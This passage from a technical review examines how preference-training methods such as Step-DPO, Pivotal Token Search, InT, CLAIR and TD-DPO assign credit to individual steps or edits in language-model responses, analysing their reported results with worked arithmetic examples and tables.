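In the arithmetic example, the judge would flag "7 × 6 = 41" and the model would regenerate everything after "10 × 6 = 60." With the values used so far, about 98% of the successful continuations would contain "42". The rest would repeat "41" and recover later, so Lai and colleagues recommend also checking that the chosen step is correct.

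This procedure largely avoids the divergence problem, because a judge has examined the rejected step and doesn't have to infer the fault from the final answer. But it depends on the judge's accuracy, and even a single step can contain valid reasoning as well as the error. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the smallest positive number that leaves the same remainder as −2505 when divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The two steps differ in method and length as well as in accuracy, so training on this pair discourages the valid method of adding a multiple of 12 along with the faulty sum.

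Lai and colleagues report that the model's own steps work better than corrections by people or GPT-4, so they have the model write the chosen step. An outside correction can be so improbable under the model that it is hard to make it more likely through training.

With about 10,000 pairs, accuracy on competition problems rose from 61.7% to 64.7% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Effects were similarly small in later tests. In *Full-Step-DPO*, the change on competition problems ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points across four models. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested seven models, including newer ones, and found changes of −0.1 to +1.4 points on competition and grade-school problems. Changes on two other test sets ranged from −1.5 to +9.6 points, but these sets have only 385 and 272 problems.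 More precise pairs may help, but most of these gains are too small to be much evidence about credit assignment.

In a second stage, the 2026 paper trains models to recover from errors. It moves the rejected step into the shared prefix and trains the model to prefer noticing and fixing the error over carrying on. In our example, the prefix would end in "7 × 6 = 41", the chosen text would flag the mistake and write "42", and the rejected text would be "60 + 41 = 101". The fix deserves a lot of credit because it would raise the chance of success from 0.05 to about 0.97. After this stage, models beat Step-DPO alone in 11 of 14 comparisons on competition and grade-school problems, mostly by less than a point. They also trained for longer, which may account for some of the difference.

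### Is one step too little?

*Full-Step-DPO* objects that Step-DPO throws away the other steps, which may also contain useful information. It therefore trains on complete solutions and weights every step with a process reward model. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, between 0 and 1, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

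The best steps of the chosen solution and the worst steps of the rejected one get the most weight. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, all the steps in a solution count equally, and when it is very large, only one step counts.

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.5$, so no step can have more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another in the same solution. With the earlier process reward scores for the arithmetic response (0.98, 0.10 and 0.60), the weights are 27%, 41% and 32%. The multiplication error gets somewhat more than an equal share, but the other two steps, whose credits were only +0.02 and −0.05, still get most of the training signal.

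*Full-Step-DPO* did better than Step-DPO on all four models, by 0.3 to 3.2 points on competition problems. Its advantage over DPO was much larger, but mainly because DPO did so badly in these experiments. DPO lowered one Qwen model's accuracy from 53.9% to 20.0% on competition problems and from 88.3% to 27.3% on grade-school ones. Such a collapse suggests unstable training more than misplaced credit. The weights in *Full-Step-DPO* add up to 1 for each solution, whereas DPO gives every step a weight of 1, so the new loss pushes about a tenth as hard on a ten-step solution. That alone might have prevented the collapse. But accuracy peaked at an intermediate value of $\gamma$, which is some evidence that the weighting itself helps.

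Labeling steps for the process reward model takes very little work. Every step in a solution is labeled good or bad according to whether the final answer is right, so a correct step like "10 × 6 = 60" gets a bad label whenever a later mistake makes the answer wrong. With 32 solutions per problem, some of these labeling errors average out. Using sampled continuations to improve the labels changed accuracy by only about a point when the model was used to choose among finished solutions. That test doesn't measure whether the scores identify the right step within a solution.

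The objection to training on a single step is strongest when a solution has several independent faults. When one error decides the result, as in the arithmetic example, the model has little to learn from the other steps. A developer can also build step pairs at other points in the same solution, provided each has a reliable label.

### Searching for the decisive token

Pivotal Token Search, the method in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, looks for the point where the chance of success changes, so it doesn't need a judge to find an error. It does need a way to check final answers. The search starts with the whole response as its first segment and proceeds as follows:

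1. Estimate the chance of success before and after the segment by sampling continuations from both points and checking their answers.
2. If the change is smaller than a threshold, drop the segment.
3. If the change is large enough and the segment is a single token, keep that token as pivotal.
4. If the change is large enough and the segment is longer, cut it in two and repeat the procedure on both parts.

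Each pivotal token yields a step pair, made of one token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The search can take both tokens from continuations it has already sampled at that point.

Here is the search on our example, with a threshold of 0.2. For simplicity, we assume that each number, symbol and full stop is one token, each cut falls near the middle, and the estimates are exact.

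| Segment | Value before | Value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole response | 0.70 | 0 | cut |
| "10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6" | 0.70 | 0.72 | drop |
| "= 41. 60 + 41 = 101." | 0.72 | 0 | cut |
| "= 41. 60" | 0.72 | 0.05 | cut |
| "+ 41 = 101." | 0.05 | 0 | drop |
| "= 41" | 0.72 | 0.05 | cut |
| ". 60" | 0.05 | 0.05 | drop |
| "=" | 0.72 | 0.72 | drop |
| "41" | 0.72 | 0.05 | keep |

The search samples continuations at five points, instead of the 18 needed to measure every token separately. It produces the same step pair as before, with "42" preferred to "41".

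The search misses a pivotal token when a later change cancels its effect within the same segment. Suppose the model writes "7 × 6 = 41. No, that's wrong: 7 × 6 =". The chance of success falls from 0.72 to 0.05 at "41" and might return to 0.75 when the model notices the error. If one segment contains both changes, the search measures a change of +0.03 and drops the segment, missing the mistake and the recovery. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* notes that the search finds every pivotal token if the chance of success is nearly monotone, meaning it almost always moves in the same direction through the solution. Responses in which a model checks and corrects its own work often don't meet this condition.

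Noise can also make an irrelevant token look pivotal. With 16 continuations on each side of the token and a true success rate of 50%, a token with no effect would pass a threshold of 0.2 about 22% of the time. With 529, the number used for one illustration in the report, this would almost never happen. To avoid wasting samples, the developers searched only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens.

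Even a correct label may be hard to generalize from. On one physics question, the model had just written "Given", and it was more likely to succeed if it continued with "the" (which led to "the vibrational frequency") than with "that" (which led to "that the potential interactions"). The label is correct for this prefix, but a general preference for "the" over "that" would be useless. The pair helps on other questions only if the model learns something about the line of reasoning that each word begins.

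The developers used these pairs in a first round of DPO and ordinary pairs of complete responses, labelled by GPT-4o, in a second. They also tested each round separately:

| | Before DPO | Pivotal-token pairs | Full-response pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

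Pivotal-token pairs helped more in mathematics, while full-response pairs helped more on open-ended requests. We'd expect this if precise credit matters most when one token can ruin an answer. But the two rounds also differed in their questions, sources of labels and number of pairs (about 250,000 in the first and 850,000 in the second), so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training on single tokens.

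### Conversations and subtitles

In a conversation, a reply may affect the outcome only several turns later, and the other speaker affects it too. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) trains models for role-played tasks such as negotiation, in which GPT-4o scores how well each speaker achieves a private goal. In each low-scoring conversation, GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered and could have been better. The model then plays out five new conversations from just before that turn, and the best becomes the preferred example if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o selects the turns in it that seem to explain the improvement, and training compares them with the same number of turns from the original.

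Taking the best of five makes an improvement likely even if the selected turn was harmless. If the original and the five new conversations were equally good on average and had no tied scores, one of the new ones would score highest 83% of the time. The improvement may also come from the other speaker, a concern Ma and colleagues raise about conversations restarted from the beginning. Restarting at the faulty turn gives the other speaker fewer chances to change the outcome but doesn't eliminate them.

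When three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choice of turn in 40 cases, they judged it correct in 68% on average, ambiguous in 27% and wrong in 5%. The next table shows how goal scores, out of 10, depended on how many turns the loss covered:

| Turns compared from the fork onwards | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One | 7.95 | 7.80 |
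| Three | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Selected by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| All remaining turns | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Comparing single turns, the smallest unit, was the least effective. The label came from the score of the whole conversation, so a single turn could easily leave out the exchange that raised the score. Using every remaining turn was also worse than using three, perhaps because it brought in pleasantries and other irrelevant text, or because the two sides had unequal lengths. Ma and colleagues' derivation requires both sides to have the same number of turns, and two of the unequal settings ruined the model.

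Subtitles are a much easier case. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization*, train a model to translate dialogue so that each spoken line lasts about as long as the original. At each line, the model samples several translations after the same prefix. The researchers discard the 20% with the lowest scores for translation quality and measure how long a speech program takes to read each of the rest. The penalty, with durations in seconds, is

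$$e^{\max(0,\;\text{translation}-\text{source})} + \max(0,\;\text{source}-\text{translation}) - 1$$

so running over costs more than finishing early. For a 2.89-second Chinese line, the chosen translation takes 2.93 seconds and has a penalty of 0.04. The rejected one takes 3.19 seconds and has a penalty of 0.35. The chosen translation then becomes part of the prefix for the next line, and the total loss adds up a separate DPO loss for each line.

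Here the score measures only the line itself, so the credit doesn't depend on how the response happens to end. The method ignores any effect that one translation has on later lines, but for duration that effect is probably small. Most qualities we want in a response are less local than duration. We can time a subtitle as soon as the model has written it, but we may not know whether a step in a proof was useful until much later.

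### When regeneration rarely succeeds

All the methods that regenerate from an error need the model to do better on a second try, which it may almost never do on very hard problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, get around this with reference solutions, which many collections of mathematics problems include. Intervention training gives a model its own failed solution and the reference. The model compares them, finds its first wrong step and writes one step to replace it. It then continues from the correct steps before the error plus the replacement. The researchers discard any replacement that reveals the final answer.

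Finding the right place matters because the first error is often far into a solution. In the failed solutions examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step.

They tested the replacements on 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts:

| Text from which the model continues | Problems solved at least once | Average success |
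|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.0984% |
| Correct prefix | 31 | 0.0726% |
| Correct prefix and original wrong step | 29 | 0.0713% |
| Correct prefix and replacement written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| Correct prefix and replacement written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

The replacement made success about 22 times as likely as it was when continuing from the error. The paper reports 32 continuations per problem, but that can't be right for every row. With 32, solving 29 of the 334 problems even once would require an average success rate of at least 0.27%, which is higher than the reported rate. About 128 continuations per problem would fit all the figures.

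Removing the wrong step made almost no difference, since success was 0.0713% with it and 0.0726% without it. The error therefore gets almost no blame under the definition of credit used here. The model would almost always have failed anyway, because its other likely steps at that point were hardly any better. The replacement's credit is much larger, at about +1.5 percentage points. Simply regenerating from the right place would have produced very few successful continuations to learn from. Most of the improvement came from information in the reference solution, although a replacement written without that information also helped a little.

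Intervention training doesn't use preference pairs. It applies ordinary supervised training to the correct prefix and the replacement, and the wrong step becomes less likely only because the replacement takes some of its probability. The researchers compared several choices of training text on 235 problems:

| Training text | Problems solved | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement, keeping only replacements that led to at least one success | 202 | 7.71% |
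| The same without this filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| With the ending added | 111 | 2.31% |

Training on the prefix helped even though the prefix contained no correction. Yang and colleagues argue that if the prefix is left out, the model may begin its solution differently after training and make different errors, so the replacement no longer applies. This is a reason to include some training signal outside the edited segment. A DPO pair would not have provided that signal from the prefix, because a prefix shared by both responses cancels in the loss.

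Adding the ending nearly halved the number of problems solved. The model had written this ending itself after seeing the replacement, and the solution reached the right answer, so a mismatch between old and new text can't explain the harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying one successful ending narrows the range of solutions the model will explore in later reinforcement learning. That could well explain why it solved fewer different problems. It explains less clearly why average success also fell, from 7.71% to 2.31%, since a model that explores less could still be right more often on the problems it can solve.

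Luck might be part of the reason. When only a few continuations in a hundred succeed, some of those few may have reached the right answer through poor reasoning, and training on the whole ending would reinforce that reasoning too. The experiment doesn't test this.

The training text was also unusually close to the model's own writing. Yang and colleagues measured how likely different texts were under the original model. Their prefixes with replacements were the most likely, followed by complete solutions that the model had rewritten with help from the reference, then solutions by another reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1), and finally the reference solutions. Models trained on each kind of text ranked in nearly the same order by success, though Yang and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal.

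Replacements were also usually under 200 tokens long, while complete responses averaged nearly 7,000, so the model's own prefix could make the average likelihood high even if the replacement, the part we care about most, was improbable. In a separate, more informative measurement, the model gave higher probability to the replacement steps after training, including those for problems it hadn't trained on.

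The researchers then ran 400 updates of reinforcement learning with GRPO. The test average in this table covers four sets of olympiad and competition problems and leaves out the training problems:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Test average | Hard training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
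| Rewritten solutions, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Replacement steps, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Learning from replacement steps more than doubled the score on the training problems compared with reinforcement learning alone, but raised the test average by only about 3 points. Training on complete reference solutions lowered the test average below that of the original model. The same references were much more useful for correcting one step than for copying in full. Training on preference pairs built from the same wrong steps and replacements would show whether penalizing the error helps beyond learning the correction.

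## Do models trained on locally edited responses improve because the edits are local?

Several groups have trained models on edited responses, and most report better results than with ordinary preference pairs. But edited pairs usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways. The two responses are more alike, and the chosen one includes improvements made by a person or a stronger model. One response can yield several pairs, and researchers often change the loss function for edited pairs. To tell whether locality causes the improvement, we need a comparison that changes only how much of the response differs.

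### Rewriting one disliked passage at a time

The span-highlighting study by CH-Wang and colleagues includes a similar comparison. It revises 277 responses one disliked passage at a time, making 1,303 edits in total, so that each response becomes a chain of successive versions. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the responses and the edits. The responses are answers about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. For each edit, the model also received the annotator's reasons for disliking the passage, such as wordiness.

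The researchers built three kinds of pair from each chain. They compared the original with the version after the first edit, the original with the final version, and each version with the one before it. They also trained a model on ordinary pairs of sampled answers, and another on only 277 of the stepwise pairs, to match the number in the other conditions. Four people then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compared answers to 138. The results are Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons:

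| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on the full rewrites | none | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, equal number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

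The practical case for this kind of feedback is good. The full stepwise model would beat the ordinary-comparison model about 73% of the time, and highlighting passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing the better answer.

The evidence for locality is much weaker. The best test compares full rewrites with an equal number of stepwise edits, because both use the same annotators and editor. The stepwise model was 8 points ahead in human ratings, which corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons, and 15 points behind in GPT-4 ratings. Training on all 1,303 steps put it ahead of full rewrites by 22 points in human ratings and 12 in GPT-4 ratings, but neither lead is statistically significant. The human ratings come from 263 comparisons among seven models, or about a dozen for each pair of models, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

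The model trained on first edits scored 95 points lower with human judges and 167 points lower with GPT-4 than the stepwise model trained on the same number of pairs, even though first edits are just as local as the other stepwise edits. First edits always correct the earliest disliked passage, while the stepwise pairs also cover later ones. Covering a wider range of faults may matter more than keeping each edit small.

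With DPO, there is a mathematical reason to expect small steps and full rewrites to teach similar things. If $y_0$ is the original response, $y_k$ the final version and $h$ the log-ratio, the gaps along a chain telescope:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\big[h(y_{i+1})-h(y_i)\big]=h(y_k)-h(y_0)$$

Each intermediate version is the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in the next. At the start of training, DPO weights all pairs equally, so the gradients from these two roles cancel, and the whole chain gives the same total gradient as one full-rewrite pair. Later in training, a full-rewrite pair contributes little once the total gap in implicit reward between its two responses is large, even if a single easy correction produced that gap. In a chain, each pair keeps contributing until its own correction produces a large gap. This could plausibly help stepwise pairs, but the ratings are too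 close to show whether it does.

But the best stepwise model didn't use DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically. They tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, which was DPO for ordinary comparisons and APO-down for all the edited pairs. APO-down initially lowers the probability of the entire rejected response, so this model's success doesn't show that training only on the edit works.

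The models for edited pairs also had supervised training on the full rewrites before preference training, but the model for ordinary comparisons did not. That stage alone lowered the human rating by 6 points, so it probably doesn't explain the edited models' advantage, though it may have prepared them to learn more from edited pairs. Because of the supervised training, even the first-edit model had been trained on every correction before preference training began.

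### The edit or the editor?

Edits contain information that ordinary comparisons lack. In the text-span study, the editor knew what a reader disliked and why, while an ordinary label records only which answer the reader preferred. The annotators also agreed little on exact spans, so a highlight marks one reader's complaint and may not mark the source of the problem. A useful control would give the editor the same complaints without their locations. If those rewrites trained an equally good model, the content of the feedback would matter more than its location.

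The same difficulty affects earlier work. For *RLHF-V*, annotators corrected about 1,400 responses to questions about images. The responses averaged 64 words, and annotators changed an average of 2.65 segments in each. A model trained on 200 of these corrections invented details about as rarely as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked responses. But the ranked responses came from another project, so the two models were trained on different text as well as different kinds of feedback. An annotator who corrects the time on a clock also supplies the right answer, which a ranking of two wrong answers doesn't provide.

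The overall improvement in that study also came from other training data. The share of responses with invented details fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Training on an existing set of questions and answers about images, without any corrections, produced half of that fall, lowering the share to 65.1%.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 lightly edit the worse response in each pair of an existing dataset. The edited version replaced the original better response, so the number of pairs stayed the same. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. The Llama model's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 51.2%, compared with 46.5% after training on the original pairs, each plus or minus 1.8 points.

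This comparison controls for the number of pairs but not for the editor's style. The better responses contained Claude's wording, and Claude also judged the final models, so a model that picked up Claude's habits could have done well even if the edits had been large. The reward model's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 85.2%, but if the evaluation pairs also contained Claude's edits, recognizing Claude's style would have helped the reward model too.

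D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did include a control for the editor's ability in their experiment with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of a Llama 3 model's answers, a method they call CLAIR. In the control, GPT-4 Turbo answers the same prompts from scratch. The rejected responses come from the Llama model in both cases, so the main difference is whether the stronger model revised a draft or wrote independently. These are the average changes on MixEval-Hard, in percentage points:

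| Chosen response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's independent answer | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

Revisions did better than independent answers with every loss. This is the best evidence here that related responses make better pairs, since a strong writer alone was not enough to make preference training work. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think independent answers do worse because they differ in many irrelevant ways, which training can reinforce as readily as real improvements. The model gave low probability to both kinds of chosen response, and their probabilities changed in similar ways during training, which counts against the explanation that revisions work better because they are closer to what the model would write itself.

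The revisions were still large, though. Turning a rejected response into its revision took 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,607 to turn it into an independent answer. The experiment supports comparing related answers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of changing one sentence.

Independent answers were also more useful when the model learned to copy them through supervised training. The best checkpoint gained 5.1 points on a later version of MixEval-Hard, close to the 6.0 points gained by training on revisions with APO-zero. On AlpacaEval, copying the independent answers gained 7.0 points and training on revisions gained 5.1. Revision made the answers much more useful for preference training, but the model could learn from the stronger model without it.

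### When is similarity useful?

If irrelevant differences are the problem, we want pairs with large improvements and few other changes. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turn this idea into a score called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{\Delta e+\Delta p+1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, which serves as a proxy for the wanted differences. The edit distance $\Delta e$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $\Delta p$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The score is high when the improvement is large relative to the total difference between the responses.

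Across models trained on different data sets, the score combining reward lead and edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for reward lead alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. Models trained on more similar pairs tended to improve more, but the combined score predicted improvement better than either measure alone.

A more direct test used a fixed pool of responses. Huang and Goyal sampled five answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and chose one pair from each set by different rules:

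| Rule for choosing the pair | AlpacaEval win rate after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6% |
| Largest reward lead | 22.4% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4% |
| Smallest difference, ignoring the reward lead | 14.8% |

Choosing the most similar answers without considering their quality removed most of the gain. Similarity was more useful when selecting for it reduced the improvement only slightly. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, choosing by DCRM instead of reward lead reduced the average edit distance by 18% and the reward lead by 15%, and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%.

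DCRM would be a risky guide to very small edits because its denominator becomes tiny. Suppose one pair has a reward lead of 0.1, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability gap of 30. Another has a reward lead of 0.001, and its edit distance and log-probability gap are each 1. The second pair gets the higher score, even though its improvement is a hundredth as large and may be noise in the reward model. However, if the reward is the correctness of the final answer, DCRM correctly gives the spliced arithmetic pair a score of zero, because both responses end in 101 and $\Delta r$ is therefore zero.

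*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of editing while keeping the editor the same. It trains Chinese-language models for therapy conversations with autistic children. If a child gives a wrong answer, the model should respond neutrally and help the child try again, instead of sycophantically affirming the mistake. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to rewrite bad replies into good ones and good replies into bad ones while changing as little as possible, which produced 912 training pairs. They also repeated the process without the instruction to keep changes small.

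Before preference training, 58.2% of a Qwen model's replies were non-sycophantic. DPO raised this to 84.1% with freely rewritten pairs and 86.8% with minimal edits. All five losses tested did better with minimal edits, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, or two to eight replies on a test set of 182 conversations. The five results share the same training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Minimal editing probably helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on it, since DPO gained 26 points with freely rewritten pairs and 29 with minimal edits.

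Highly local pairs failed in a study of grammar correction. In *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*, Liang, Yang and colleagues usually pair a correct sentence with a poor correction sampled from their model. They also tried pairing it with the learner's original sentence. This pairing failed even though it would seem ideal for credit assignment, since the two sentences differ only where the learner's sentence needed correcting.

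On one English test set, preference training with the original sentences as rejected responses lowered a Llama 2 model's F0.5 score from 72.3 to 37.7, while training with the usual pairs raised it to 74.8. F0.5 gives more weight to avoiding false corrections than to finding every error. The lower-scoring model found slightly more errors, but only about a third of its changes were right.

This is probably because every rejected response copied the learner's sentence and every chosen one changed it. The pairs contained the right corrections, but the model also learned a simpler rule from them, which was to change the sentence. Even when two responses differ only slightly, a model can learn the wrong lesson if the same unwanted difference appears in every pair.

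### Does extra weight on the edit help?

Another way to test locality is to give the edited words more weight in the loss while keeping the same pairs, so that the editor and the number of pairs stay constant. *RLHF-V* gives each token in a corrected segment five times the weight of an unchanged token, then divides by the total weight. If 10 of 64 words were corrected and each word were one token, the corrected words' share of the weight would rise from 16% to 48%.

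Liang and colleagues give a weight of 8 to the first token of each edit, which they call the pivot token, 4 to the other edited tokens, and 1 to the rest. *TD-DPO* applies weights only to the rejected response, with 2 for tokens that differ and 0.5 for shared ones.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues use a reward model that scores every token and averages the scores over a response. If unchanged tokens get the same score in both versions, the difference should come from the edit. But this works only when the two responses have the same length. Suppose an edit adds 10 tokens to a 50-token response. If the shared tokens all score $r_s$ and the new ones $r_n$, the edited response leads by

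$$\frac{50r_s+10r_n}{60}-r_s=\frac{r_n-r_s}{6}$$

The reward model can increase this lead by lowering the scores of the shared text just as easily as by raising those of the new text.

The next table compares equal treatment of all tokens with extra emphasis on the edit:

| Measure | Equal treatment | Emphasis on the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions and answers with invented details (lower is better) | 57.5% | 55.5% |
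| Win rate with Claude's edits | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Non-sycophantic replies, Qwen | 86.8% | 92.3% |

The first difference amounts to three of 146 responses, and extra weight also increased mistakes about numbers. The second difference is well within the margin of error. With token-level rewards, PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four, but the training pairs also differed in that comparison.

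The grammar result is better evidence for weighting by location, because the methods compared use the same pairs. A Mistral model improved by a similar amount, from 74.0 to 75.9. With weighting, the Llama 2 model also made fewer unnecessary changes on the same test set (1,111, compared with 1,450 after DPO) and missed only slightly more errors. However, the weights strengthen the training signal overall as well as shifting it towards the edits. Shuffling the weights among tokens, as suggested earlier for other weighting methods, would separate the two effects.

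TD-DPO had the largest gain, and it also beat DPO by about 10 points on two other models. But its asymmetric weights reduce the signal from shared text and also make the text before the first edit more likely, somewhat like supervised training on good text. The log-ratio of a token in this prefix cancels in DPO, but TD-DPO weights it +1 in the chosen response and −0.5 in the rejected one, which leaves +0.5.

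This may be why TD-DPO kept replies more fluent than DPO did. After DPO, the Qwen model's replies averaged 17.8 tokens, up from 9.5, and contained much more repetition. The model had also become less likely to produce the marker that ends a reply. As we saw earlier, DPO tends to make a good ending less likely when both responses share it, and every ending includes this marker. With TD-DPO, replies averaged 7.8 tokens and repetition was rare.

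Lai and colleagues found that results got worse when they set the weight of shared tokens too close to zero, and also when they removed shared tokens from both responses. The most localized loss was therefore not the best. They suggest that shared text stabilizes training, which fits the finding in *InT* that including the correct prefix helped models learn from replacement steps.

### Errors inserted on purpose

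An editor can also deliberately make a good response worse. In RISE, the method from *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu and colleagues have a model corrupt its own correct steps and pair each original with the corrupted version. The chosen text comes from the model's own solution, so these pairs don't give it a better answer written by someone else.

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers used one edited pair per problem and one ordinary pair of correct and incorrect solutions. Removing one kind at a time gives a comparison with equal numbers of pairs:

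| Training pairs | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Complete solutions only | 88.3% | 58.2% |
| Edited steps only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| Both | 88.4% | 59.9% |

Training on edited steps was as useful as training on complete solutions, even though each edit changed only around ten tokens. Making the edits local therefore neither raised nor lowered accuracy by itself. Training on both kinds of preference pair gave the best result on competition problems.

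The combined training used twice as many pairs, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues used more edited steps per problem with this model, and also when they sampled more solutions so that more problems had both a correct and an incorrect one. The model may learn different things from the two kinds of pair. Complete solutions contain errors the model made, including mistakes in its overall approach, while edited steps target slips within a calculation.

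An analysis of the remaining errors supports this explanation. GPT-4o classified the first error in each wrong solution, and its classification was right in 46 of the 50 cases that people checked. RISE reduced substitution mistakes and omitted terms, but training on complete solutions alone did not. RISE inserts these same kinds of error, so the content of the edits seems to influence what the model learns. Accuracy on competition problems was also higher with a random mixture of inserted errors (59.9%) than when one type dominated (58.6% to 59.0%).

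None of this required finding a faulty step. RISE edits the steps of a correct solution and picks some of the resulting pairs at random, without checking where the model tends to fail. If the model would almost never write the inserted error, making it even less likely achieves little. The model in our arithmetic example writes "7 × 6 = 41" 27% of the time, so inserting that error would be useful, but inserting "7 × 6 = 900" probably wouldn't be. Xu and colleagues have the model do its own editing because they expect it to choose tokens where it is prone to mistakes, but they don't measure how probable those mistakes were beforehand.

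### How much follows from the first corrected token?

Liang and colleagues also measured how a local edit affects the text after it. They took poor corrections from their model and replaced the pivot token of each faulty stretch with the right one. They then either kept the other words or had the model rewrite everything after the corrected token. Rewriting scored 6.7 F0.5 points higher than replacement alone on one data set and 5.2 points higher on another.

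In one of their examples, the model's poor correction reads "He could be wanted to guard the national image", and the right version begins "He might want to guard". Replacing "could" with "might" gives "He might be wanted to guard", which is still wrong. If the model continues from "might", it can write "want" and complete the correction. The first token is then valuable mainly because it makes the right words more likely to follow, and a splice loses that benefit because it keeps the old words that come after.

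The experiment probably overstates the effect of the corrected token. The researchers select poor corrections by sampling several candidates and taking the one furthest from the right answer. A fresh attempt would often be better than this worst candidate even without a correction. Regenerating after the original wrong token would show how much of the gain comes from trying again.

Giving extra weight in training to the pivot token, the one that changes the rest of the sentence, added only 0.4 to 0.6 points beyond weighting the whole edit. The pivot token may therefore not need much more emphasis than its neighbours. When the model generates text, the new ending follows automatically from the corrected token, whereas an editor who replaces a single word has to notice that the other words no longer fit.

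## When does an edited response become incoherent, and what harm does that do?

An edited segment has to fit the text around it, and the model in training has to be able to learn from it. It can fail in three ways, shown here with a chosen response for "17 × 6":

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The old ending contradicts the edit | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = **42**. 60 + 41 = 101. | Measure the ending's probability before and after the edit |
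| The edit has a different style | 10 × 6 = 60. **Multiplying seven by six, we obtain forty-two.** 60 + 42 = 102. | Test whether a simple classifier can recognize the editor's wording |
| The model would hardly ever write the edit | 10 × 6 = 60. **7 × 6 = 7² − 7 = 42.** 60 + 42 = 102. | Measure the edit's probability after its prefix |

An edit can have one of these faults without the others. For example, the "42" in the top row is what the model would usually write, and the only problem is in the text after it.

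### Does the old ending still fit?

With the figures used earlier, changing "41" to "42" lowers the log-probability of the later text "60 + 41 = 101" from −0.1 to −9. A drop that large is a good reason to repair or discard the pair, because the loss still includes the old ending. In the photograph example, changing "brown dog" to "black dog" should barely affect the probability of the sentence about the lamp.

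A high probability shows only that an ending follows naturally from the text before it. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first token of a wrong passage had a low probability during DPO training, but the tokens after it were much more likely because they followed from the first mistake. The check also works only if the model gives conflicting text a lower probability. If an edit changes a character's age from 30 to 40, a weak model may assign the old birth year two paragraphs later the same probability as before.

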